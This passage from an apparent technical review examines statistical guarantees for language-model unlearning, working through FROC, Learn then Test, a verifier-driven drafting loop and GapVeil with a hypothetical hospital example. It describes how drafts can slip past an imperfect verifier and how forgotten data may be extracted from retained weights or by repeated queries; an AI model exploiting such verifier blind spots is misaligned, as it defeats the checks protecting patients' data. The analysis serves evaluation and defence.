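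Kang and colleagues state the result as a limit on the loss of a single test example, which may be where FROC's error began. However, in their proof they compare B with the expected loss, and in their summary of earlier work they give the guarantee for the average loss. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), where the bound originated, also states it for the average loss.

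The notation in both C-RAG and FROC can cause another mistake. They write the binomial half of the formula as an "inverse binomial cumulative distribution function" with the sample average as an input. In standard statistical software, a function of that name returns a number of leaks, not a leakage rate. For the 330 leaks in 1,100 answers, it returns about 303, or 27.5%. Because the formula takes the smaller of its two halves, a developer who used this function would report an "upper bound" below the observed rate of 30%. The correct calculation finds the leakage rate at which 330 or fewer leaks would be sufficiently unlikely.

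In C-RAG's experiments, which used Llama-2-7B and four text datasets, the average losses on test samples stayed below the bounds and often came close to them. Kang and colleagues also proved a version for a test population that differs from the calibration population by at most a stated Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. This version increases the sample average by an amount that depends on that distance, then applies a similar formula. Goh and colleagues also plot their risk against a Hellinger radius and say the radius is part of their formula, but it does not appear there.

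### Conditions that FROC does not meet

The bound doesn't apply to FROC's unified risk, even as a limit on the average, because the theorem requires losses between 0 and 1 and the example above had a unified risk of 1.32. A binomial leakage rate can't be 132%, and the exponential half of the bound contains a logarithm that is undefined when the average loss is above 1 and the limit is below 1.

The forgetting threshold B is also defined circularly, because it is part of the unified risk and FROC computes it from the average of that same risk. A developer could look for a value of B that satisfies both equations, but the loss would then depend on the calibration data, and the theorem needs a loss fixed beforehand.

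Another difficulty is that s and u describe a whole setting. FROC calculates them from average text losses and accuracies, so each setting has one unified risk, and averaging it over the reference set returns the same number. The bound requires n separate losses because it uses their independence to limit how far a sample average can stray from the expected value. The scores also depend on the other settings in the grid. If a developer adds a setting with a lower retain loss than any before it, every other setting's risk goes up, even though those models haven't changed.

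For a claim about forgetting, the choice of reference examples matters most. Goh and colleagues describe the conformal unlearning risk as an estimate of the probability that forgotten samples still influence the model's predictions. They require the reference set to be disjoint from the forget set, but otherwise describe it only as representative of the target data distribution. Disjointness would be sensible if the reference set contained new questions about the forgotten material, since calibration examples should be new to the system. But a hospital's ordinary questions would also fit the description, and a model could answer all of them well while revealing the diagnosis of every former patient it was supposed to forget.

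The developer can repair these faults by giving each answer its own loss between 0 and 1, fixing every threshold in advance, and drawing separate samples of forget and retained prompts. The 6,000 forget samples in FROC's evaluation would have been plenty for such a test, provided that nobody had used them for unlearning. With three methods to compare on one model, a method with 43 or fewer leaks in 6,000 answers would have met a 1% limit at 95% confidence. For graded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a different bound, which is tighter when the losses vary little.

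### A valid choice among three settings

Suppose the hospital's team has made three unlearned versions of its model, using a gentle, a moderate and a strong setting. Before testing them, the team decides that the leakage rate may be at most 2% (α) and the failure rate on retained questions at most 5% (γ), with 95% confidence. It then gives each version the same 1,000 forget prompts and 1,000 retained prompts, all new and independently drawn, and records one answer per prompt.

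The team applies Learn then Test with exact p-values, and the larger of a setting's two p-values decides whether it passes.

| Setting | Leaks in 1,000 | p-value for the 2% limit | Retained failures in 1,000 | p-value for the 5% limit | Larger p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 40 | above 0.99 | 5 | below 0.000001 | above 0.99 |
| Moderate | 8 | 0.0019 | 20 | below 0.000001 | 0.0019 |
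| Strong | 3 | 0.000003 | 90 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With three settings, the Bonferroni correction reduces the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.05/3, or 0.0167. Only the moderate setting passes, because the gentle one leaks too much and the strong one damages the model too much. The team can say with 95% confidence that the moderate model's leakage rate is at most 2% and its failure rate on retained questions is at most 5%.

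If the moderate model had leaked 12 times, it would have failed, even though its observed rate of 1.2% would have been well under the 2% limit. A model that leaks at exactly 2% produces 12 or fewer leaks in 3.8% of samples, which is above the 1.67% cutoff. The moderate model could have leaked at most 10 times and still passed (p = 0.010), since 11 leaks give p = 0.020. If the moderate setting had been the only one tested, the cutoff would have been 5% and the model would have passed with 12 leaks.

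If the hospital hasn't set its limits before the test, the team can build a lookup table like FROC's, but one that supports a guarantee. The team computes an exact upper bound for each of the six rates, using δ/6 for each, so all six bounds hold together with 95% confidence. For the moderate setting, the bounds are about 1.8% for leakage and 3.3% for retained failures. The hospital can then look up any pair of limits, even one chosen after seeing the results. Because the correction covers six rates, these bounds are slightly looser than a test of two limits fixed in advance.

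### Why one weighted score is not enough

A team could instead add the two rates and set a single limit, such as 7%, the sum of the separate 2% and 5% limits. If the true rates equalled the observed ones, the gentle setting would score 4.0% + 0.5% = 4.5% and pass comfortably, although it leaks at twice the rate the hospital permits. Its excellent answers to other questions would offset the leaks, but the former patients gain nothing when staff get better answers about someone else.

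Different weights can close this loophole, but they also reject some settings that meet both of the hospital's limits. If the team requires 2.5 times the leakage rate, plus the failure rate, to be at most 5%, no setting can pass with a leakage rate above 2% or a failure rate above 5%. But a setting with 1.5% leakage and 3% failures now scores 6.75% and does not pass.

A single score also doesn't show whether a setting unlearns too little or too much. A score of 4.5% could mean 4% leakage and 0.5% failures, which calls for more unlearning, or 0.5% leakage and 4% failures, which calls for less. Separate limits on leakage and failures preserve this distinction, which is a practical argument for the pair of conditions in the output-based definition by Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay.

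Angelopoulos and colleagues made the same choice for a program that finds objects in photographs. They set separate limits for missed objects, badly drawn outlines and wrong labels, instead of using average precision, the combined measure by which developers usually judge such programs. Each of the program's three parameters could affect all three error rates, so they had to choose the parameters jointly. When they chose the setting that came closest to the limit for labels, the other two error rates were further below their limits than necessary.

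A weighted score is still useful after the test, for choosing among settings that have passed both limits.

### Searching a larger grid

A search can involve many more than three settings. Four methods, five learning rates and ten training lengths make 200 combinations, which lowers the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.00025. At most six of the 1,000 answers to forget prompts may then leak, so the moderate setting, with eight leaks, would fail.

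*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this loss by splitting the calibration data. The method uses the first part to estimate both rates for each candidate setting and discards any setting that another beats on every measure. It then orders the remaining settings by the larger of each setting's two p-values and runs fixed-sequence testing in that order on the second part.

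If the hospital's team uses half of its prompts for each stage, it has 500 forget prompts for the final test. At a cutoff of 5%, a setting can leak up to four times (0.8%) and still pass, compared with 0.6% under the Bonferroni correction on all 1,000 prompts. The moderate setting would pass if its eight leaks fell evenly between the halves and no setting ahead of it failed. The gain is modest here but grows with the number of settings, because the second-stage cutoff stays at 5% however many settings there are.

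The first stage needs no guarantee, so the team can use any search method, including one that tries only a fraction of the grid. This helps in unlearning because every setting requires a separate training run. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues applied the method to a problem that needs less computation: making trained language models run faster by skipping layers, words or parts of the computation, while limiting the loss of accuracy. If no setting passes, their procedure returns none.

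The need to train new models also limits what a lookup table can guarantee. In Learn then Test's original examples, a setting adjusts the output of one fixed model, so it works the same way each time. An unlearning setting produces a new model for every forget set and random seed. The hospital's certificate therefore covers only the moderate model that the team tested. If 20 other patients ask for deletion next month and the team reuses the same setting, the certificate won't cover the resulting model.

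FROC's lookup table is meant for quickly choosing settings in later systems, so it would need evidence about the recipe, with each whole deletion request counting as one sample. Even with an error-free check of whether each resulting model met both limits, a team would need 59 independent requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the recipe fails on at most 5% of requests. A hospital that receives only a few requests a year would do better to test each new model.

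## Checking and revising answers before they are released

A hospital could leave its model unchanged and use an elaborate output filter to check each answer before anyone sees it, instead of having to test a new model after every deletion request. To protect another patient, it would add that patient's name to the filter's list.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, list many unlearning methods that don't change the model's parameters. Some detect prompts about forgotten material and corrupt them before they reach the model. Others combine the model's token probabilities with those of a second model, steer its internal activations, or filter the finished text. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues at Google add a conformal guarantee to this approach. They are mistaken in calling their method the first to unlearn at inference time (while the model is answering,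 not by training it), because several of the methods above date from 2024.

### Drafting under a verifier

In the Google method, a language model receives a question and an instruction to reveal nothing about a named person. A second language model, the verifier, scores the first model's draft answer from 0 to 10, with higher scores for revealing less. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the system releases the draft. Otherwise, the first model receives all its earlier drafts, with the verifier's reasons for rejecting them, and writes a new one. This continues until the verifier accepts a draft or the number of drafts reaches a limit T.

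Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also considered a simpler approach, which draws many independent drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one. They found that it needed too many drafts and that feedback led to an acceptable answer sooner.

The number of drafts depends on the question. The team told a model to reveal nothing about J. K. Rowling. When asked about her first novel for adults, the model produced an acceptable refusal on its second draft. A question about when the first Harry Potter book was published took 21 drafts. The first draft gave the exact date, and the last said that a popular fantasy series had appeared in the latter half of the 1990s.

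That last answer still contains some true information. The verifier's instructions define a score of 10 as revealing nothing and scores from 7 to 9 as a minor leak. The calibration experiments set λ at 9, so an acceptable answer may hint at the forgotten material.

### Setting the limit on drafts

Some questions might take hundreds of drafts before the verifier accepts one, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues limit the number of drafts to T, which they choose by split conformal prediction. They let the model revise its answer to each of m calibration questions until the verifier accepts, and record how many drafts each question takes. They then sort these counts from smallest to largest and set T to the count at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

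Their Lemma 1 concerns a new question drawn independently from the same population as the calibration questions. For the answer y that the system releases,

Pr(verifier's score for y ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

To prove this, let t be the number of drafts the new question would need without a limit. If t is at most T, the loop stops at an accepted draft. If t is greater than T, the verifier has rejected every draft, including the best one. The system therefore releases an accepted answer exactly when t ≤ T.

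The new question comes from the same population and goes through the same loop, so its count t is exchangeable with the m calibration counts. The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction then implies that t ≤ T with probability at least 1 − α.

The published proof assumes that all counts differ. Many will be equal because counts are whole numbers, but the lemma still holds, since ties can only raise the probability that t ≤ T.

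The lemma guarantees only that the verifier accepts the answer, and only on prompts like those used for calibration. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues treat acceptance as equivalent to revealing nothing about the forgotten data. That is true only if the verifier makes no mistakes, a condition discussed in the next section. The lemma also doesn't limit failures on questions about retained data.

For the hospital, a 90% target would be far too weak. To have the verifier accept 99% of answers, the hospital would need at least 99 calibration questions. With exactly 99, T would be the largest number of drafts any of them needed, so a single question that needed unusually many drafts could set the limit for the whole system. Adding a patient to the list takes no training, but it changes the population of questions. If staff ask about the new patient in ways that need more drafts, the old limit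 may be too low, and the hospital would have to calibrate again.

### A version with a confidence level

Lemma 1's guarantee is marginal, so an unlucky calibration set can give a limit on the number of drafts at which the verifier accepts fewer than 90% of answers. In an appendix, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use Learn then Test to obtain a high-probability guarantee. For each candidate limit, the null hypothesis is that the acceptance rate is below the target c. The developer applies a Bonferroni correction and chooses the smallest limit for which the null hypothesis is rejected.

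The appendix suggests the Hoeffding p-value e^(−2m(a − c)²), where m is the number of calibration questions, a is the share with an accepted answer, and c is the target share. As printed, the formula wrongly gives a small p-value when a is far below c, because it squares the difference. If the target is 90% and the verifier accepts answers to only half of 100 questions, the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁴ and the limit passes easily. A developer who then chose the smallest passing limit might pick one of the worst. The p-value has to be 1 whenever a is below c.

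Even with this correction, Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice. To support a 90% target at 95% confidence, it needs 150 calibration questions for a single limit and 300 for twenty candidate limits, all with accepted answers. The exact binomial calculation needs only 29 accepted answers for a single limit.

The Bonferroni correction isn't necessary here either. A question that gets an accepted answer within ten drafts also gets one within twenty, so raising the limit never lowers the acceptance rate. The developer can therefore use fixed-sequence testing, starting with the highest candidate limit. With 100 calibration questions, a limit passes if at most four of them need more drafts than it allows, so the lowest limit that could pass is the 96th smallest draft count. Lemma 1 would use the 91st. The stronger guarantee thus requires more drafts on hard questions, and the reported experiments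 use only the limits from Lemma 1.

### Results and costs

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested versions of Google's Gemma model with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and used the larger Gemini 3 Pro as the verifier. Their questions came from RWKU, WMDP and Wikipedia Person Unlearn (WPU), in which a model must forget 100 people with Wikipedia pages. They calibrated on a tenth of each dataset and set α at 10%. The table gives the limit on drafts, the average number of drafts per question, and the share of answers with an acceptable score.

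| Questions | Limit, 12B | Average, 12B | Accepted, 12B | Limit, 27B | Average, 27B | Accepted, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, level 1 | 47 | 10.2 | 96.4% | 55 | 9.2 | 92.9% |
| RWKU, level 2 | 75 | 12.6 | 88.9% | 74 | 19.9 | 89.6% |
| RWKU, level 3 | 57 | 12.8 | 91.9% | 60 | 13.2 | 90.7% |
| WPU | 41 | 10.6 | 89.5% | 53 | 11.5 | 88.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 43 | 10.6 | 94.1% | 13 | 5.3 | 91.7% |
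| WMDP, chemistry | 27 | 5.4 | 88.5% | 14 | 3.4 | 80.7% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 100 | 15.5 | 89.6% | 16 | 4.3 | 91.1% |

Seven of the 14 acceptance rates are below the 90% target, but six of those are within two percentage points of it, and all 14 average 90.3%. These shortfalls don't contradict Lemma 1, which allows some calibration sets to give limits that are too low.

The exception is the larger model on chemistry, at 80.7%. WMDP has only about 400 chemistry questions, so a tenth of them is a calibration set of about 40. With a set that small and no ties, the true acceptance rate would be this low about 4% of the time. Chance could explain the result, but a hospital that drew such a calibration set would release rejected answers almost twice as often as it intended. The team also measured acceptance on the whole dataset, including the calibration questions, so the rates are a slightly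 less independent check.

The limits are much higher than the averages because a few questions need many more drafts than the rest. Each draft requires one call to the model and one to the verifier. If staff ask 5,000 questions a day about former patients and each takes ten drafts on average, the hospital pays for 100,000 calls instead of 5,000. The prompts also grow because each one includes all the earlier drafts and comments. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the method lightweight, which is fair if the alternative is retraining and few people ask about the forgotten material. For a busy service, answering could eventually cost more than training.

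### The claim of 93% fewer errors

The paper's headline result is a reduction in unlearning errors of up to 93%. In the introduction, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say this is relative to state-of-the-art methods, but in the conclusion they say it is relative to "vanilla LLM responses", the ordinary answers of a model that has not undergone unlearning, which are much easier to improve on. They do not state which dataset and baseline produce the figure, so it cannot be taken as an improvement over the best alternative. For WPU, they report that forgetting scores improved by up to about 46% over the best baseline.

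The baselines were ordinary answers, the best of ten independent drafts, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. The best-of-ten baseline had no feedback and was limited to ten drafts, while the new method could use up to 100 on hard questions. Both used a similar number of drafts on average, so the comparison is reasonable for average compute but less so for the hardest questions.

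The gradient ascent baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained it for ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Tiwary and colleagues, who used other models and a learning rate ten times smaller, stopped after two and a half passes because ten passes would have made the model useless. Overtraining would mainly make the baseline look worse on retained questions, where the Google method performed about as well as the unchanged model.

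### When the drafts run out

If the verifier has rejected every draft when the limit is reached, the system releases the one with the highest score, even though it failed the test. At a 90% target, this may happen for one forget question in ten, or nearly one in five in the chemistry case. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do not report separately how revealing these answers were. Answers scoring 8.9 and 2 both count as failures, but they could have very different consequences for a patient.

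The team notes that popular questions are difficult to unlearn, as in the Harry Potter example, so these failures are probably most common for the facts the model knows best. Someone who repeats a question about such a fact may well reach the limit again.

A safer system would replace the failed draft with a fixed refusal. The verifier's instructions allow a refusal to score 10, so nearly every released answer to an open question would then be acceptable at any limit, even T = 1. The conformal calculation would no longer be needed to control leaks, and would only limit how often the system uses the fixed refusal.

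The experiments don't show how much the revisions add, because they did not include a system that refuses as soon as the first draft fails. The verifier rewards answers that are completely uninformative about the person, so a long series of revisions often ends in an answer no more useful than a refusal. Revision could still help with a question only partly about the forgotten person, because the system could answer the rest. A vague answer may also be less conspicuous than a fixed refusal, which reveals that the name is on the list. But the accepted answer about Rowling's first novel for adults also disclosed that the model was programmed to avoid information about a specific individual.

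WMDP's multiple-choice questions are different because the answer must be one of four letters. If the system reliably avoids the correct letter, a user can ask repeatedly and pick the option that never appears, so the system would leak the answer despite a low accuracy score.

### Rejecting drafts by comparing two models

GapVeil, the method of Tiwary and colleagues, drafts answers with the original model and checks each draft by comparing its probability under the original model and under an unlearned version, so it needs no outside verifier. For each token in the answer, it subtracts the log probability under the unlearned model from the log probability under the original model, then averages these differences to get the gap. A large gap means that unlearning has made the text much less likely, which suggests that the draft contains forgotten material.

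Some unlearning methods leave hardly any gap between the original and unlearned models. For these methods, Tiwary and colleagues first apply GapWiden, a further round of training that penalises a gap below 6 on answers in the forget set and pulls the gap towards zero on retained answers. A gap of 6 means that the original model assigns each token, on average, about 400 times the probability that the unlearned model does.

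GapVeil releases a draft if its gap is no larger than a threshold τ. Otherwise, the original model tries again without the content words of the rejected drafts, which it would otherwise tend to repeat. If three further attempts also fail, GapVeil releases the draft with the smallest gap, so, like the Google method, it can release an answer that failed its test.

The threshold has no finite-sample guarantee. Tiwary and colleagues choose the τ that maximises

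0.85 × (share of forget examples flagged) + 0.15 × (share of retained examples passed).

This is a weighted score, so it has the weakness described in the previous section. A threshold that flags 99% of forget examples but passes only 60% of retained ones scores 0.9315, while one that flags 92% and passes 99% scores 0.9305. The rule therefore selects the first threshold, even though it blocks 40% of retained answers. The paper does not describe a separate calibration set or calculate a bound for new questions. A developer could add a guarantee by freezing the whole system, drawing new forget prompts and applying the exact bound to the number of leaks.

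Tiwary and colleagues tested GapVeil with eleven unlearning methods. On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter model that had to forget 20 authors, the average score on retained questions rose from 0.631 to 0.955 because the original model now wrote the answers. The forgetting score (one minus the share of new content words from the true answer that reappear) rose from 0.904 to 0.927. On the news part of MUSE, forgetting also improved, but the score on retained questions fell from 0.569 to 0.380. Tiwary and colleagues attribute this drop to the many names and themes that the forget and retain sets share, which cause GapVeil to reject good answers to retained questions.

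GapVeil is also meant to hide which questions are on the forget list. Tiwary and colleagues simulated an outsider who looks for refusals, repetition and other odd behaviour, and measured the outsider's advantage as the distance from chance, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. Across the eleven methods, the advantage ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 without GapVeil and from 0.11 to 0.15 with it. The worst cases improved greatly, but some signal remained. The main results table gives near-perfect scores for this property, partly because its formula gives full marks whenever an attack does worse than chance. Tiwary and colleagues point out that an attacker could reverse the guesses in such a case.

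Many of the sample answers replace true details with invented ones. The system said that one fictional author's parents, a nurse and a civil engineer, were an environmental scientist and a dietitian. This is harmless in a benchmark, but a hospital can't let its model invent diagnoses for real patients. Other answers stayed close to the truth, such as one that described an author who teaches at the University of Karachi as holding a post at a leading university in Pakistan.

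The gap shows that the provider has made a second model that assigns low probability to the forgotten answers. GapWiden trains this unlearned model to separate forget examples from retained ones, and it does so almost perfectly. Tiwary and colleagues present the gap as evidence of deletion that a provider can audit, but the original model still answers users, so the audit does not show that the patient's data has stopped influencing the service.

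### Knowledge that stays in the weights

Checking answers has strong practical advantages. A developer can start without retraining the model or finding the documents it learned about a person from, and finding them all may be impossible for someone like Taylor Swift. Because the model is unchanged, it also keeps its general ability. In their case for output control, Alkhatib and colleagues argue that people should prefer a model that trained on their data but is certified not to reveal it over one that never trained on their data but may reveal it. The Google method is an attempt at such a certified model, although its certificate covers only whether the verifier accepts the answer.

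The model still holds the information, so anyone who can use the model without the checks can ask for it directly. The parameters therefore have to stay private, especially with GapVeil, because Tiwary and colleagues warn that the enlarged gap could help an attacker who obtains the weights to extract the deleted data.

Changing a model's weights doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge it was meant to forget. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that a simple linear decoder could still recover information about forgotten data from a model's internal activations after unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning left activations in the first two-thirds of a model's layers nearly unchanged and mainly altered the later ones. Both results suggest that training a model to forget often suppresses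 an answer near the output, much as a filter does. Neither shows that an ordinary user could recover the information.

*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning in agents, language models that can use tools and search for information. It counted a leak if a secret appeared anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results, retrieved text, final answer or summary. When the secret was in the weights, none of twenty published methods that change the weights demonstrably removed it. The only method that forgot selectively under this test corrupts the input and leaves the weights unchanged. On this evidence, a developer can't assume that editing the weights protects a secret better than intervening at inference time.

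In one case from the same benchmark, a filter removed a person's date of birth from the final answer, but the date remained in the result of the agent's database search. When the secret was in the prompt or in the stored documents, agents leaked it on 22% to 86% of queries. Tests modelled on TOFU and MUSE found no leaks because they examine only what is in the weights. How much a secret in a tool result matters depends on who can see the agent's intermediate steps, since it does not reach users who receive only the final answer.

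A drafting loop creates intermediate text. In the Google method, the rejected drafts are the most likely to contain a diagnosis, and the system sends each one to the verifier and includes it in the next prompt. A hospital that used an outside company's model as the verifier would be sending that company the information it had promised to forget. Even if it ran the verifier on its own servers, the hospital would have to keep the drafts out of its logs and away from staff.

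## Errors by the judge that decides what counts as a leak

Any bound calculated from a verifier's verdicts limits the rate of reported leaks, not the rate of actual leaks. Suppose a verifier reported the eight leaks in the hospital's 2,000 answers, but it detects only half of all leaks and never flags a clean answer. The rate of reported leaks is at most 0.72% with 95% confidence, but the actual leakage rate may be twice as high, at 1.44%, which is too high to support the hospital's 1% claim. A larger sample wouldn't correct for the missed leaks, because it would only measure the reported rate more precisely.

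### What each kind of test misses

Text overlap is the test that takes the least computation, but it can count a false answer as a leak and miss a real one. If the true answer is "The patient was treated for diabetes", the false answer "The patient was treated for asthma" shares five of its six words in order and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.83. "She takes insulin because her blood sugar is too high" reveals the diagnosis and scores 0. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples of both errors on unlearning benchmarks. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgements on 360 queries and found poor agreement. They also gave the question and the true answer to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its judgements matched the human ones almost perfectly.

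Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't depend on how the model words its answer, since the answer is one letter. But a model that fails to pick the right option may still be able to explain the material in its own words. The result can also depend on the options offered. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing a single option brought back correct answers. A 1% limit on correct answers would also make no sense, since guessing alone gets about 25% right.

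A language-model judge can recognise a paraphrase, but its error rate is usually unknown. Researchers often check one judge against another. In *REDaCT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o chose the same one of four labels for 94% of 100 answers to forget questions. This agreement suggests the labels are accurate only if the two models don't tend to make the same mistakes. In *GRACE* (2026), three other judges agreed less well about whether answers leaked, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

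*MLUBench* (2026) made the more useful comparison with people, having two doctoral students score the results of one unlearning method under the same instructions as GPT-4o. Across ten test conditions, the two sets of scores differed by up to 7 percentage points, and neither set was always higher. In one condition, GPT-4o gave 7% and the students gave 1%. The paper calls the scores highly consistent, which is fair for ranking methods, but a six-point error is far too large for testing a 1% limit.

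### A verifier that has the true answer

In the Google method, which revises an answer until a verifier accepts it, the verifier's prompt contains the true answer to the question. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues could supply it because they were using benchmarks, but a live system may not have it. The hospital could look up a diagnosis, but a company that has promised to forget a celebrity would need a correct answer to every question anyone might ask. Without the true answer, the verifier can recognise only facts it learned in training, which for Gemini include many about J. K. Rowling and presumably none about the hospital's patients.

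A verifier has a different error rate and a different typical number of drafts when it isn't given the true answer, so the developer has to calibrate with the prompt that the live system will use. Supplying the answer also carries a risk, because the verifier's reasons go into the next drafting prompt and may quote the answer.

Even a verifier with the true answer may apply too lenient a standard. The reply that ended the 21-step revision placed the first Harry Potter book in "the latter half of the 1990s", which correctly narrows the date (June 1997) to a five-year span. A reader could reasonably call this a significant factual detail rather than a minor leak, and such a detail scores only 4 to 6 under the verifier's instructions. If the hospital's system said that a patient fell ill in the late 1990s, the patient might well call it a leak. No amount of calibration data would reveal this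 disagreement, because the verifier's verdicts define success.

### The guarantee for a noisy verifier

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues extend their guarantee to a verifier that makes mistakes. Let e be an upper limit on the probability that its verdict on the released answer differs from a perfect verifier's. Their Corollary 1 assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the answer, and concludes that

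Pr(released answer is truly acceptable) ≥ (1 − α)(1 − e).

The proof multiplies two probabilities. The verifier accepts the released answer with probability at least 1 − α, and an accepted answer is truly acceptable with probability at least 1 − e. If α and e are both 10%, the bound is 81%.

To keep the true failure rate within a limit α, the developer has to calibrate for a stricter limit, (α − e)/(1 − e), where e is the verifier's error rate. With a 1% limit and a 0.5% error rate, the stricter limit is about 0.5%, which doubles the minimum number of calibration questions from 99 to 198. If the error rate is 1% or more, the stricter limit is zero or negative, and no calibration set is large enough.

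The independence assumption is doubtful because a verifier probably misses subtle hints more often than blunt statements. Dropping it weakens the guarantee only slightly if e describes the released answers. The verifier rejects the released answer with probability at most α and misjudges it with probability at most e, so the answer is truly acceptable with probability at least 1 − α − e. In the example, this lowers the guarantee from 81% to 80%. A harder problem is that a developer is likely to measure e on answers that don't represent the released ones.

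### Why accepted drafts contain more errors

The obvious way to estimate e is to have people check the verifier's verdicts on a random set of drafts. But the system releases the drafts that the verifier accepts, and these are not a random set. Suppose each draft is acceptable with probability p, each verdict is wrong with probability e, and all of this is independent. Then

Pr(acceptable, given that the verifier accepts) = p(1 − e) / (p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e).

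If p and e are both 10%, then 100 of 1,000 drafts are acceptable and 900 leak. The verifier accepts 90 of the acceptable drafts and 90 of the leaking ones. It misjudges 10% of all drafts, but half of those it accepts leak. The table gives the share of accepted drafts that are truly acceptable.

| Acceptable drafts (p) | Verifier wrong 10% of the time | Verifier wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
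| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 50.0% |

A developer who entered the 10% error rate in the corollary, with α at 10%, would expect at least 81% of released answers to be acceptable. With p at 10%, only about half would actually be acceptable. Allowing more drafts doesn't help, because it raises the chance that the judge accepts a draft but not the chance that an accepted draft is acceptable.

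Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling for models that write programs and try again until one passes a set of tests. Resampling can't reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong. These false passes were more common for weaker models, and when the researchers counted the harm from false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

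In unlearning, the share of acceptable drafts, p, is lowest for the facts the model knows best, so accepted answers to questions about those facts are the least trustworthy. If only 10% of drafts are acceptable and the hospital wants at most 1% of accepted answers to leak, the verifier can accept no more than about one in 900 leaking drafts, even if it never rejects a good one.

The formula is too pessimistic because the Google method gives the drafting model feedback, which should raise p from one draft to the next. But it also treats the verifier's mistakes as random and independent, which is too optimistic. A verifier that always overlooks hints about dates will reject draft after draft until the model produces such a hint, and then accept that draft. Feedback may speed this up by telling the model what the verifier objects to.

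### What the noise experiment tested

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corollary by corrupting Gemini 3 Pro's feedback. They flipped each verdict with 10% probability and sometimes replaced its written reasons with those for an earlier draft. They used the unaltered Gemini as the true verifier. The share of truly acceptable answers was above the corollary's bound at every target they tried.

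This shows that selection did not break the bound on average for those questions, perhaps because feedback raised p quickly. Results on the hardest questions could still be poor. The paper also reports that the number of drafts rises steadily with the error rate, which is puzzling. When fewer than half of the drafts are acceptable, random flips should end the loop sooner, because they turn more rejections into acceptances than the reverse. With p at 10%, the expected number of drafts should fall from 10 to 5.6. Misleading feedback could explain the rise, or the team may have counted drafts until the unaltered Gemini accepted one.

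More importantly, the experiment treats Gemini's judgments as always correct, so if Gemini accepts the answer that hints at the 1990s, that answer counts as a success. The artificial errors are also unrelated to what a draft contains, unlike a real verifier's errors.

### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of released answers and apply the exact bound to their labels. This accounts for the selection effect because the sample comes from the answers users receive. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, 299 labelled answers without a leak are enough. The labellers need relevant subject knowledge, because a clerk may not realise that a drug's name reveals a diagnosis.

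Since human labels are expensive, several methods use a few of them to correct a large number of automatic verdicts. Let t be the share of leaks that the verifier flags and f the share of clean answers that it flags by mistake. If the true leakage rate is R, the flagged rate is tR + f(1 − R), and therefore

R = (flagged rate − f) / (t − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Suppose the hospital's verifier flags 90% of leaks and 2% of clean answers. If it flags 56 of 2,000 answers (2.8%), the corrected leakage rate is (2.8 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 0.9%.

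The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of t and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. Its simulation used a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. The usual 95% interval, calculated from the judge's raw verdicts, almost never contained the true accuracy, while the paper's interval contained it about 95% of the time.

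If the hospital estimated f from 300 clean answers and t from 50 leaks, the standard error of its 0.9% estimate would be about 1 percentage point. Running the verifier on a million more answers would reduce the error only to about 0.9 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test. It converts the limit α on leaks into a limit on flagged answers, f + (t − f)α, which is 2.88% for the hospital, then subtracts a margin for chance in both the verdicts and the human labels. With the numbers above and 95% confidence, the verifier would have to flag fewer than 1.4% of answers for a model to pass. It flags 2% even when nothing leaks, so a clean model would almost certainly fail. To give a clean model an even chance of passing, the team would need unlimited verdicts and about 675 labelled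 clean answers, while direct checking needs 299 labelled answers.

The margin relies on a normal approximation, which can fail when errors are rare. If the verifier flagged none of the 300 clean answers, the formula would estimate f as zero with no uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues reduce this problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

### Prediction-powered inference

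Prediction-powered inference corrects the flagged rate without estimating t and f. The team runs the verifier on all the answers, has people label a random subset, and adds the average difference between labels and verdicts on that subset to the flagged rate. If people find 3 leaks in a subset of 350 answers and the verifier flags 10 in the same subset, the difference is −2 percentage points, so a flagged rate of 2.8% across all the answers becomes an estimated leak rate of 0.8%.

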